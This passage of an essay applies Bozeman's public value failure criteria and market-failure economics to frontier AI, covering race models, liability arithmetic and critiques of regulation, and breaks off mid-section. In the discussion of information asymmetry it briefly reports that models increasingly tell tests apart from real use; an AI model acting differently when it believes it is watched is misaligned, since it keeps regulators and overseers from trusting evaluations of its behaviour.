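# Public value failure in the private development of frontier AI

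## What a public value failure is, and who builds frontier AI

A public value failure occurs when neither the market nor the public sector provides what is needed to achieve a public value. Public values are a society's broad agreements about the rights and benefits its citizens should have, the obligations they carry, and the principles their government should follow. Barry Bozeman, an American scholar of public administration, developed the concept of public value failure as a counterpart to market failure, in which a market allocates resources inefficiently. Private firms produce almost all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Few scholars have applied Bozeman's criteria to frontier AI, so most judgments about AI based on them are inferences from his texts rather than published findings.

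Bozeman (2002) observed that policy analysts tend to ask whether a market works, and to call for government only if it does not. *Public-Value Failure* asks instead whether an essential public value is going unprovided, regardless of whether the market is efficient. The article's subtitle, "When Efficient Markets May Not Do", adapts a 1958 remark by the economist Francis Bator that people may reasonably prefer some other arrangement even where markets are efficient. Bozeman's extended example was the sale of human organs. A kidney market could have honest prices, willing sellers, grateful buyers and good information on both sides, and an economist might find very little inefficiency in it. Nearly every country still forbids the trade, largely because people do not think the poor should have to sell parts of their bodies.

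### Public values and the terms that sound like them

Bozeman's *Public Values and Public Interest* (2007) defines a society's public values as those that provide normative consensus about the rights, benefits and prerogatives that citizens should and should not have, about what citizens owe to society, the state and one another, and about the principles on which governments and policies should rest. The consensus is about how things ought to be, even if practice differs. A country can hold that every child should learn to read while many of its children do not, and Bozeman wants analysts to notice that gap. The consensus must also be society-wide, so a conviction that only one party or profession holds does not qualify, however strong it is. Bozeman concedes that pluralistic societies have deep divisions over public values, and that individual values may never add up to a consensus.

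Public values are much steadier than public opinion, which is volatile both in what people worry about and in which way they lean. New values emerge and old ones fade mostly after great social change, as generations pass. A poll in which most people want stricter rules for AI is therefore weak evidence of a public value on its own. A right that courts have enforced for fifty years, under governments of different parties, is far better evidence.

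Public values also differ from public goods. A public value concerns what people should be able to count on, whereas a public good is defined by how it can be used and sold. *The Social Implications of Public Science Policy*, Bozeman's slides for a workshop on agricultural research, uses the standard definition from policy analysis, in which a public good is one that many people can use at once without using it up, or one that a seller cannot easily withhold from people who do not pay, or both. Fireworks over a harbor are a public good, but no society thinks its citizens have a claim to them. A place in a primary school is not a public good, since the school can turn a child away and a full classroom has no room for one more, yet most societies agree that every child should have a place.

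Bozeman also distinguishes public values from the public interest, which he treats as an ideal consisting of the outcomes that best serve a community's long-run survival and well-being. Public values are easier to identify because societies write many of them down.

Readers are most likely to confuse this idea with Mark Moore's "public value," in the singular. Moore, of Harvard's Kennedy School, published *Creating Public Value*, a book about the work of public managers, in 1995. He argued that a government manager's job is to create public value, just as a business manager's job is to create private value. In *Reflections on The Public Value Project*, Moore (2018) recalls wanting a method to help people in particular government positions decide what to do with the state's money and authority. With his best-known tool, the strategic triangle, a manager checks whether an aim is worth pursuing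 for the public, whether it will win political support, and whether the agency can carry it out.

Moore and Bozeman both worried about the growing dominance of markets over states. Moore objected in particular to the fashion for treating citizens as customers. An official who makes someone pay taxes or stop polluting, he points out, can hope for grudging compliance at best, and whether the person feels satisfied is beside the point. Bozeman and Johnson (2015), in *The Political Economy of Public Values*, class Moore's theory as a "management improvement" approach and observe that he takes no specific position on which values a society should realize. Bozeman's theory is about those values. Moore's advice is for officials who hold public authority, which the chief executive of an AI company does not. Bozeman's approach still applies to frontier AI, because it concerns what a society goes without,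 whoever ought to have supplied it.

### Why private development alone never proves a failure

Under Bozeman's definition, a public value failure occurs only if the market and the public sector both fall short. Other researchers have kept that condition. *Public Value Mapping*, a project of the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO) at Arizona State University, adopted it to judge innovation policy by more than its contribution to growth.

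The fact that private companies build a technology does not show that any public value goes unmet. Private bakers make most of the bread in rich countries, and few people there see a public value failure in that, because shops sell it cheaply and welfare programs help those who cannot pay. Drug companies make most vaccines, and governments buy them and give them out. A government can supply a public value without producing anything itself, by passing laws, inspecting, subsidizing or buying. So anyone who alleges a public value failure in frontier AI has to examine how governments use all these tools, as well as what the companies do.

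Under the same condition, an unenforced statute does not count as provision. State ownership does not guarantee provision either, since a government laboratory could keep its work as secret as any company does.

Bozeman sometimes shortens "public value failure" to "public failure", which can be confused with "government failure". Economists use "government failure" for an intervention that leaves matters worse than the problem it was meant to correct. A public value failure can occur even when the government has done nothing.

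### The criteria

Bozeman identifies public value failures using a list of criteria, each describing a way in which public values go unmet. His 2002 article had seven, and his later slides include an eighth, on public information. The table gives all eight. The seed and organ cases come from Bozeman's own writing. His 2007 book has a chapter on the "terminator gene", and *Public values and public failure in US science policy* (Bozeman and Sarewitz, 2005) uses genetically modified crops and the organ market as case vignettes.

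| Criterion | What goes wrong | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Values articulation and aggregation | Political processes are too weak to voice public values and turn them into decisions | Long-serving committee chairs in the US Congress of the 1950s block civil rights bills |
| Imperfect monopoly | Private parties provide something that a society reserves for government | A corporation makes a secret agreement with a foreign government |
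| Imperfect public information | Citizens know too little to make informed judgments | Officials draft national energy policy behind closed doors with company executives |
| Benefit hoarding | Individuals or groups capture benefits that should reach people widely | A company engineers crops with sterile seed, so that poor farmers cannot replant |
| Scarcity of providers | People agree that a service is necessary, and no one is available to supply it | The US government privatizes its Landsat satellites before a market for the images exists |
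| Short time horizon | Decision makers take a short view where a longer one would show harm to a public value | Energy research policy leaves out the cost of climate change to later generations |
| Substitutability | Decision makers treat a distinctive resource as replaceable, or its loss as payable in money | A developer drains an old wetland and digs a new one elsewhere |
| Subsistence and human dignity | Vulnerable people lose the basic conditions of life | Poverty drives people to sell a kidney |

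Some of the names mislead. "Imperfect monopoly" refers to the government's monopoly over functions such as diplomacy or the courts, which becomes imperfect when private parties also perform them. It does not refer to a dominant firm that overcharges. High profits alone are not benefit hoarding, since a firm can earn a great deal from a luxury that no one thinks should be shared.

Bozeman proposed these criteria by analogy with market failure, and Bozeman and Johnson describe them as set against the market-failure criteria and influenced by them. Both lists include a lack of information, among buyers for economists and among citizens for Bozeman. But economists derive their list from a theorem that states the conditions under which competitive markets are efficient, so each market failure is the breakdown of one condition. Bozeman's list has no such theorem behind it, and nothing guarantees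 that it is complete or that its items do not overlap. For example, if a company hides the dangers of a drug, the case falls under both public information and subsistence. So it would be a mistake to add up the criteria that a technology meets and treat the total as a score.

In 2015, Bozeman and Johnson proposed adding two criteria to the list. The first is the public sphere, which they define as open communication and deliberation about public values and about collective action that bears on them. They regard it as a precursor, since a democracy can hardly find out what its public values are without it. The second is progressive opportunity, meaning the social conditions that give people an equal ability to use their talents and reach their own goals. They distinguish this from equality of outcome, because talents and experiences differ.

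This fits the modest use Bozeman intended. He offered the criteria in 2002 to help people diagnose problems and deliberate about choices between values, not as a formula for reaching verdicts. He admitted in his slides that public value mapping, the research method he built on the criteria, was "not yet a stable methodological construct".

### The public value grid

Bozeman drew a grid to show how his question relates to the economist's. One axis runs from market failure to market success and the other from public failure to public success, so a case can succeed on both, fail on both, or succeed on only one. In the slides he places eight examples on the grid: tobacco sales in 1950, tobacco sales in 2007, the commercialization of the internet, elementary and secondary education, higher education, municipal public works, environmental regulation and polio inoculation. The placements suggested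 here follow from his definitions and may not match his own.

Polio vaccination is an example of market failure and public success. Each vaccinated child also protects the children around it, so parents who weigh only the benefit to their own child will buy too little vaccine. Public campaigns made up the difference. Sewers and water mains in well-run cities are in the same category.

Tobacco in 1950 looks like the opposite case. Companies sold a cheap, legal product to willing customers in a thriving market, while smokers died of it and governments did next to nothing. An economist could object that most smokers did not know the risk, so the market was failing too. That would move the case to the cell where both fail, but it would still be a public failure. The second entry for tobacco, dated 2007, suggests that its position had changed, since there would otherwise be little reason to enter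 the same product twice. Cigarettes were much the same by then, but American governments had imposed health warnings, taxes, age limits and smoking bans.

Reasonable people will disagree about which cell other examples belong in. Pollution is the textbook market failure, but whether environmental regulation counts as a public success depends on the regulation. Schools succeed by this standard in some places and decades but not in others. The commercialization of the internet was a market success by almost any measure, but readers will judge its public side differently depending on whether they think first of access, privacy or the quality of public debate.

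That last difficulty also applies to frontier AI. A model may sell well to customers who are happy with it, but that is evidence only about its place on the market axis. Its place on the public value axis has to be judged separately for each value, since the same company may serve one and thwart another. The question of whether "AI" as a whole is a public value failure is therefore too broad for the grid.

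### A three-part test

Bozeman's definition does not specify how much an analyst must show to establish a public value failure. The following test turns the definition into steps that apply in the same way to every criterion. Bozeman did not publish the test in this form, but each step draws on his work.

1. Name the public value, and give the evidence that society agrees on it.
2. Show the mechanism that thwarts the value.
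3. Show that no one else supplies it.

Advocates most often skip the evidence that people agree on a value. Bozeman's slides suggest mission statements and statutory guidelines as indicators, and constitutions, treaties and long-settled court decisions would also serve. The value must be specific enough that one can check whether it has been met, such as "People should know the reasons for an official decision against them." Everyone can agree that "AI should benefit humanity", but that statement rules out almost nothing.

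A mechanism is a step-by-step causal account of how present arrangements keep the value from being realized. Monica Gaughan and Bozeman's study of cancer research is a good example. They laid out the reasoning behind American cancer policy as a causal chain. From 1948 to 1971, the reasoning was that government funding for basic science would lead to unspecified benefits. Later, lowering the cancer rate became the explicit goal, and planners added comprehensive cancer centers as a step between the science and that goal. Gaughan and Bozeman compared the chain with what actually lowers cancer rates and found gaps, including patients' access to health care, that a count of discoveries would not have shown. Bozeman warns from experience that analysts usually have to invent a program's causal logic because nobody has written it down. The hope that more capable AI models will bring some kind of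 benefit to people in general resembles the postwar chain. Gaughan and Bozeman did not draw that parallel, but their method suggests how to examine it.

To show that no one else supplies the value, an analyst has to look beyond the firm in question to its competitors, regulators, universities, charities and foreign governments. Bozeman's definition requires this step because a public value failure occurs only when both the market and the public sector fall short. A value can also be partly met, so the analyst should say how fully it is met.

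Landsat, the American program of satellites that photograph the Earth's land surface, illustrates the test. The public value was a continuous, affordable record of the land for science and public planning. The federal government had built four satellites for this purpose in the 1970s and 1980s and operated them itself, which is the evidence of agreement on that value. The mechanism was the way the program was privatized in the mid-1980s. According to the National Academies' *Toward New Partnerships In Remote Sensing* (2002), the White House budget office had approved Landsat on the assumption that a growing market would pay for all future satellites, and policy makers took the market's slow early growth for a failure of the program. The private operator then had to cover its costs from a small number of buyers, so it raised prices, and many scientists could no longer afford the images.

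No other supplier filled the gap. The French satellite SPOT began selling images in 1986, but also at commercial prices, and it could not extend the record that Landsat had begun in 1972. The US government, which had run the program, had stepped back. The case therefore met all three parts of the test until Congress returned Landsat to public hands in 1992. The same privatization would have passed if the market had been large enough or if Washington had bought images for researchers, so private ownership alone did not make it a failure.

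### Who builds frontier AI

One general-purpose model can write, program, analyze images and answer questions, whereas an older AI system did a single job, such as reading addresses on envelopes. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts its training data well, which takes enormous amounts of text and computing power. They then build products around it, such as chatbots and agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, so one that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now.

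As of late 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest publicly available models. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, also compete near the top. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot build the leading models that anyone can download and run, and like the American developers, they are companies rather than public bodies.

Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models released in 2024, according to the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, cited in Kim's *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (2026). "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", so the figure is only a proxy for companies' share of frontier development, where the cost of entry is higher.

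Eunji Emily Kim, a researcher on technology and international security, contrasts this with the history of the internet. Its forerunner, ARPANET, began in 1969 as a US Defense Department project that linked four university computers. For two decades the state set the research agenda and the technical standards. The private firms that rushed in during the early 1990s built on protocols that public institutions had designed, so the government kept some control over the foundations. With large language models the order was reversed. Private investors had held back from the early internet, but the commercial promise of machine learning was visible early. A few technology firms already had the data and skilled staff, and later the computing power, and they built the foundational layer before governments had considered how to govern it. Kim's contrast is a little too clean, since public money paid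 for much of the earlier university research on neural networks, the technique behind these models, but it holds for the models themselves.

Kim concludes that governments have lost both influence over the technology and sight of where it is heading, and that the companies do not fully understand their models' abilities either. Yet she does not think a state must own a technology to govern it, and gives genetically modified crops as an example. Governments in the 1990s ran no rival biotechnology programs, but they decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to prove safety. In his book, Bozeman is much more suspicious of the same technology and questions whether cheaper food alone justifies it. The two judgments are compatible because Kim is writing about safety rules and Bozeman about who benefits and who controls the seed. A government can secure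 one public value in a technology and neglect another, which is a good reason to run the test one value at a time.

Developing frontier AI costs billions of dollars a year for chips, data centers, electricity and staff. Companies raise the money from investors, from customers or, at Google and Meta, from advertising profits. Few universities or charities could find such sums, and most governments would struggle to. So when the test turns to who else might supply a public value, few candidates could build a frontier model of their own, though many more could regulate one, buy access to it or pay for others to use it.

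## The market-failure case for regulating frontier AI

The usual economic argument for regulating frontier AI starts from market failure, the other axis of Bozeman's grid. Economists' list of market failures comes from a theorem that markets are efficient when four conditions hold. No buyer or seller can be big enough to set prices, buyers must know what they are getting, sellers must be able to charge everyone who benefits, and prices must cover all the costs of a trade, including costs to outsiders. "Efficient" here means only that nobody could gain without someone else losing, which can be true of a very unequal society. If one of the conditions fails, a government may be able to improve on the market's result, which is the standard reason for regulation.

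*The Failure of Market Failure* (Zerbe and McCurdy, 1999) traces the concept of market failure to the British economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1932 that "certain specific acts of interference" could raise national income where private and social returns diverged. In 1954 the American economist Paul Samuelson observed that no decentralized price system could determine how much to produce of a good that everyone consumes together. By the 1990s, textbooks had turned the concept into a procedure in which an analyst identifies the type of failure, finds the remedy that suits it, and chooses the least intrusive version that would work. The analyst must also check that the government would not make matters worse, so a market failure is a necessary but not sufficient reason to intervene. The procedure entered American government in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, under whose guidelines federal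 officials were to determine whether a problem was a "significant market failure" before they recommended a regulation.

### Four failures in frontier AI

An externality is a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction that the price does not reflect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images of people who did not consent to them. The user gets the image, the developer may get a fee, and the victim, who is outside the transaction, suffers the psychological and social harm. The report treats this as a typical market failure. It adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

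Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists to assess 24 risks over three rounds and showed them one another's reasoning. The specialists judged developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies most responsible for addressing the risks, and users and the general public most exposed to them. Some of this gap is normal. Airline passengers are also more exposed to risk than aircraft engineers, but they choose to buy a ticket and can pick another airline. The externality is the risk to people who bought nothing from AI developers.

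Safety research is a public good when a company publishes it. A method for detecting deception in one developer's model may work on every other developer's models, and one developer's use of it doesn't prevent others from using it. Each company would therefore prefer that others pay for the research. Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, have the same problem, since a good test for whether a model can help build a biological weapon is useful to the whole industry. A company can avoid the problem by keeping its methods secret, but then its rivals have to duplicate the work or go without.

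*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 article on frontier AI, argues that companies neglect the forward-looking research needed to investigate and reduce possible catastrophes. It also acknowledges that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, which companies do pay for. For example, a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. The claim of underinvestment therefore applies mainly to research that customers would not notice.

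Information is asymmetric when one side of a deal knows much more than the other. In the textbook case, used-car buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer an average price, so owners of good cars decline to sell. A customer can quickly find out whether an AI model writes decent code, but not whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen. A developer that spends heavily on preventing such misuse cannot easily charge more for it, because customers have no way to check.

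Regulators also know less than developers about frontier models. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up, and how their models did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting intellectual property or improving security. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The companies also have internal models more capable than any the public can use. Their report lists information asymmetries separately from market failures, because it is concerned with what policymakers need to know. It also notes that developers themselves cannot reliably predict how a model will behave once people use it, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real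 use, so disclosure would not give regulators everything they need to know.

Market power arises when a firm is big enough to influence prices. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several reasons an early leader in AI might stay ahead. Its users generate data that improve the model, its best internal models speed up work on the next ones, and its customers find it hard to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits. Training costs are also rising so quickly that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. For now, several American and Chinese companies compete near the frontier, so market power is more of a prediction than the other three failures.

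### An example: releasing a model early

Suppose a company could earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model before testing is complete, and that doing so would raise the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by half a percentage point. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The expected cost to society is half a percent of $10 trillion, or $50 billion, so early release leaves society $30 billion worse off in expectation.

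Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion. Even if courts held it liable for all the damage, it could not lose more than that. It therefore weighs an expected loss of $5 billion (half a percent of $1 trillion) against its $20 billion gain and releases the model. Its managers have calculated correctly and may have told shareholders the truth. On these numbers, only a company worth more than $4 trillion would hold back. A start-up worth $100 billion would face an expected loss of only $500 million, so companies with less to lose have a stronger incentive to take the risk.

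The example leaves out the customers. If they would gain more than $30 billion from early access, over and above what they paid, then the release would be worth the risk to society after all. Choi and colleagues work this out for a single developer. In their model, an unsafe technology causes total damage *D*, of which the firm pays *L*. A safe one earns the firm a profit of 1 and gives consumers an extra benefit *C*. The firm and society will draw the line at the same level of risk only if

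*D* / *L* = 1 + *C*.

In the example *D* is ten times *L*, so *C* would have to be nine. Customers would have to gain $180 billion from a release that earns the company $20 billion. If they gained less, the company would take some risks that society would refuse. The formula also implies that a firm that had to pay for all the damage, while capturing only part of the benefit, would be too cautious, which advocates of regulation mention less often.

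### The race model

The company in this example decides alone, whereas real developers also worry that a rival will get there first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays its arrival but lowers the risk of "doom", the paper's term for an existential catastrophe.

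Adding firms makes this race more dangerous. If more firms share the same total resources, they devote a larger part of the total to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Intuitively, a lone developer has nobody to overtake, so speed only brings its prize forward and it can be careful. With each new rival, a firm has more reason to hurry, and its own precautions are less likely to matter, since they protect the world only if that firm wins.

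The model also has a critical market size. With fewer firms than this, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm, even allowing for doom. With more firms, the expected value is negative, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains why in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. Doom would also hit firms that had stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

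A much simpler calculation than the economists' shows how this can happen. Suppose that AGI has a one in five chance of causing doom, whoever builds it. Doom has a payoff of −500 for every company, and AGI without doom has a payoff of 100 for the company that builds it. The winner's expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20. A company whose rival wins gets no prize but shares the risk of doom, so its expected payoff is −100. If two companies race with equal chances of winning, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 80 − 100 = −60.

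| One company's expected payoff | Its rival races | Its rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| It races | −60 | −20 |
| It stays out | −100 | 0 |

A company that expects its rival to race should race too, since −60 is better than −100. It should stay out only if it trusts its rival to do the same, in which case both would be better off. If the rival is racing, the expected loss from doom is 100 whatever the company does, so it does not affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that this loss cancels out in the same way in a model of when firms deploy AGI, and concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect.

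A company in the race can care about the whole loss and still go ahead, whereas the company in the early-release example ignores most of the damage because it could never pay for it. Making companies liable for more of the damage would therefore help with the early release but do little about the race, where the worst outcome might leave nobody to sue.

### What the race model implies for policy

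Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find four kinds of policy that can make people better off, though each does so only in some circumstances.

Commitments can help if rivals believe them. When one firm convincingly binds itself to move more slowly and spend more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and every firm may end up better off. This may also explain why executives have called for regulation while spending billions on the race. They are often suspected of wanting rules that keep out smaller competitors, but Bueno de Mesquita suggests they may also want common rules because these relieve the pressure to cut safety to keep up. The model allows for this motive but cannot show which one executives have.

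Limits on resources such as computing power delay AGI, because firms with more resources always reach it sooner. Their effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources tend to make AGI safer because firms can use them for precautions as well as progress, so a limit could reduce the resources they devote to safety. Above the critical market size, limits reduce the risk.

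Consolidation into fewer firms slows the race. Dziuda suggests combining it with support for the remaining firms, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. This conflicts with the usual treatment of market power. An antitrust authority that broke up a dominant developer would correct one market failure and, if the model is right, worsen another. The four failures are not ranked, so an official who found both would have to judge which did more harm.

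The fourth policy is cautious public entry. A government-backed project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private competitors to be more careful. UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland as a country moving in this direction. The result depends on the government's caution, because a government that tried to win the race would be just another competitor. That is a real possibility, since Bengio and colleagues report that governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important.

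The model assumes that whoever is first gets an enormous reward, although a close second in AI has often done well so far. Its result about adding firms also assumes that the industry's resources are fixed, but a new entrant may bring new investors. Their money would speed up development further, but some of it might go to safety.

The evidence that developers feel this pressure is suggestive. The insurance article points to a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Several developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but according to Bengio and colleagues there is little evidence on how well these work over time. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, specialists rated competition between developers or states as one of the two most severe of the 24 risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe,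 such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if current practices continued. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarize expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

### When competition makes AI safer

Competition can also make firms wait too long or release too early. Choi and colleagues extend their model to two firms, each of which can release its technology now or test it for a period first. Release shows for certain whether the technology is safe, while testing catches an unsafe one only some of the time. The first firm to release keeps more than half the market. If that advantage is large, both may release too early, even though they would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. They find it more likely when the two technologies are similar, because if one firm's product is safe,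 the other's probably is too, so a latecomer with a safe product is likely to face an established rival.

But similarity also means that each firm can learn from the other's experience. When testing is not very informative, a firm may prefer to let its rival release first and learn from the result, so there can be too little early release. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the outcome in the model changes from a race to the bottom, to firms holding back too much, to neither firm releasing without testing because the risk is so high. Choi and colleagues still conclude that the race to the bottom justifies regulating AI risk. They also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, which suits a faulty chatbot better than AGI.

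In another model, competition can even lead firms to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies downstream firms, which build their products on another company's AI model, such as travel agencies that use the same model for customer service. If an agency's chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency's own reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. The agencies then negotiate their fees, add their own safety training and compete for customers.

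Tsoy finds that the agencies spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximize the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take customers from the others. That is a gain for the agency, but much of it comes at its rivals' expense. Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency's incentive to cut accident costs is larger than the industry's by a factor of

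(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where *m* is the number of agencies and γ measures how similar their services are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3.

However, that comparison is with a cartel, not with a market that has fewer firms. In the same model, each agency spends less on safety as more agencies enter, because each sells and earns less. Total safety investment can also fall, until there are enough agencies to make it worthwhile for the provider to do more.

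The provider tends to invest too little in safety. Its safety training helps every agency at once, but in negotiations it receives only part of what that help is worth. The agencies would pay for more safety training if they acted together, but each negotiates separately. This is the same public-goods problem, one level up the supply chain. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety requirement would raise investment, although a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market or lead agencies to avoid AI.

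The race model and Tsoy's model can both be right, because they deal with different harms. When a travel agency's chatbot gives bad advice, the agency bears the loss, and customers can go elsewhere. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, whereas the loss in the race model falls on everyone, careful or not. The insurance article similarly argues that fierce competition should produce considerable safety investment against many kinds of accident, while catastrophic risks go neglected. On this evidence, the market-failure case is fairly weak for errors that embarrass a company in front of its own customers, and much stronger for harms that are large, shared and hard to trace.

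### Market failures are everywhere

Richard Zerbe and Howard McCurdy, two professors of public affairs, argue that an analyst learns very little from finding a market failure, because markets always fall short of the ideal. Their reasoning rests on transaction costs, the costs of finding other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing agreements.

Suppose a factory's pollution does $125,000 of damage to a neighbor, and a device to stop it would cost $100,000. Stopping the pollution would produce a net gain of $25,000. If the two sides could reach a deal for less than that in lawyers' fees and lost time, they would, and the externality would disappear. So where an externality persists, reaching a deal must cost at least as much as the deal would be worth.

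The early release fits this account. It causes $50 billion in expected harm and earns the company $20 billion, so stopping it would produce a net gain of $30 billion. The people at risk could in principle pay the company to wait, but billions of them would have to find one another, agree on a price and collect the money, which would cost far more than $30 billion.

Zerbe and McCurdy add that because bargaining always costs something, externalities arise wherever people deal with one another. A homeowner who plants no flowers may lower the value of every house on the street, and a slow driver delays everyone behind. Analysts who look for market failures "can find them anywhere they look", so the concept can justify almost any intervention. They compare it to the old medical theory of bodily humors, which led doctors to prescribe bleeding. In a shorter article, Zerbe and McCurdy (2000) call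 the idea relatively harmless as a general reason for having governments, but blame bad policy on its use as a diagnostic test. Bourne (2019), in *Economic Affairs*, adds that critics of markets should compare them with realistic alternatives, rather than with an ideal that no government could achieve either.

Defenders of the framework reasonably reply that they never meant to regulate trivial externalities such as those from flower beds. They look for large failures and ask whether a government can do better. Zerbe and McCurdy grant that careful analysts work this way, but say that what counts as "large" often reflects the analyst's politics. Brookings' *Government Failure vs. Market Failure* sets out a stricter procedure, in which an analyst who finds an externality must still ask whether there is evidence of a serious market failure, whether the policy reduces the inefficiency, and whether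 it does so at the lowest reasonable cost.

For frontier AI, the answers to these questions are mixed. Whether the failure is serious depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If the early release raised the risk of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.5, the expected damage would be $5 billion and the company would be right to go ahead. The externality would still exist, but a rule against early release would do more harm than good.

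There is even less evidence on the other two questions. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged it too soon to say in detail how new requirements in the European Union, South Korea and California would affect companies' practices or the actual risks. The criticism therefore shows that the argument for regulation depends much more on estimates of probability and damage, and on whether regulators can do better, than on whether AI fits a textbook category of market failure. It does not show that frontier AI should go unregulated.

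### Are AI's harms too diffuse for the model?

In *Governing Hyperobjects*, the economist Jason Potts (2025) raises a different objection, that the standard model does not suit AI. Under that model, regulators correct an externality by identifying who caused it, measuring the harm and changing that party's incentives, which works for pollution from a factory. Potts regards AI as a "hyperobject", the philosopher Timothy Morton's term for things, such as global warming, that are so spread out in space and time that people only ever encounter parts of them. Nobody can stand outside such a thing, observe all of it and steer it. Potts concludes that conventional regulation of AI is bound to fail, and prefers rules that communities and software enforce from within the system.

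Some of this agrees with more conventional research. Bengio and colleagues also say that AI's harms can be hard to trace to particular design decisions, and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, the businesses that use the applications, and individual users. They think it is unclear whether existing liability law can handle these problems.

But some of Potts's own examples count against so strong a conclusion. Governments regulate two of the listed hyperobjects, global warming and nuclear waste, by taxing or capping emissions and by licensing storage sites. This regulation is imperfect, and far too slow in the case of warming, but that does not show that it cannot work. Potts also concedes that a regulator can easily identify and target any particular AI system in use, and says the difficulty lies in how AI as a whole is evolving.

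That concession matters a great deal for frontier AI because, although the harms may be diffuse, their source is concentrated. A small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education that reach billions of people. Bengio and colleagues mention this concentration as a danger, because a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it, but it also means that a regulator would have only a few developers to watch. Potts's objection is therefore a serious problem for any scheme that tries to identify who caused a harm after it occurs, and a smaller one for rules that apply to developers before they release a model.

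## Identifying public values and bringing them into decisions

An economist looking for a market failure can infer what people value from what they will pay. An analyst using Bozeman's criteria must instead state which values a society shares, and a skeptic can fairly ask whose values those are. Trade associations and campaigners against AI companies will each tend to find that society agrees with them. The analyst therefore needs a better method than intuition to show that a "public value failure" is more than a policy they dislike.

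### Where to look for public values

Bozeman and Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, look for public values in four places: constitutions and laws, official policy statements, surveys of core values, and inventories compiled by scholars. Each has weaknesses that the others partly make up for.

Laws carry the most weight, because a legislature had to pass them and later legislatures kept them. Since 1938, American law has required drug makers to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Airliners also need federal certification, but carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards. These laws are good evidence that Americans expect protection from dangerous products, and weaker evidence that they expect an official to approve each product first. Laws can also preserve the values of whoever held power when they were passed. An analyst who read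 only Mississippi's statutes in 1950 would have wrongly concluded that its people agreed on segregation.

Policy statements are easy to find, but they can make governments seem to agree more than they do. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) compares the AI policies of the European Union and five countries and concludes that they broadly share values such as transparency, fairness and accountability. It also reports that their priorities differ. The EU puts fundamental rights first, the United States emphasizes innovation and security, and China emphasizes social stability and state security. Governments can also mean different things by the same value. For example, two governments could both endorse transparency when one means that citizens may inspect the state's algorithms and the other means that companies must explain theirs to the state.

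Surveys of core values measure beliefs that people hold for decades, such as whether everyone deserves an equal chance in life. They rarely cover AI, so the analyst has to argue how a general belief applies to a particular case involving AI.

Torben Beck Jørgensen and Bozeman published the best-known inventory of public values in 2007, listing 72 that they found in the public administration literature. An analyst can use such a list to avoid overlooking a value, but it doesn't establish which value should take priority. For example, it includes both openness and secrecy, which conflict when a company decides whether to publish the details of a dangerous model.

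Bozeman and Sarewitz concede that consensus is sometimes missing. On abortion in the United States, for example, further reading will not reveal one, and an analyst should then report that the criteria don't apply. This limits the method, but it also answers part of the objection, because an analyst who is willing to accept that there is no consensus differs from one who always finds that the public agrees.

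### Testing values with an experiment

In *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson (2021) used a preregistered survey experiment to try to measure how much people care about particular values when a government uses AI. Earlier researchers had mostly listed such values, whereas Schiff and colleagues wanted to rank them.

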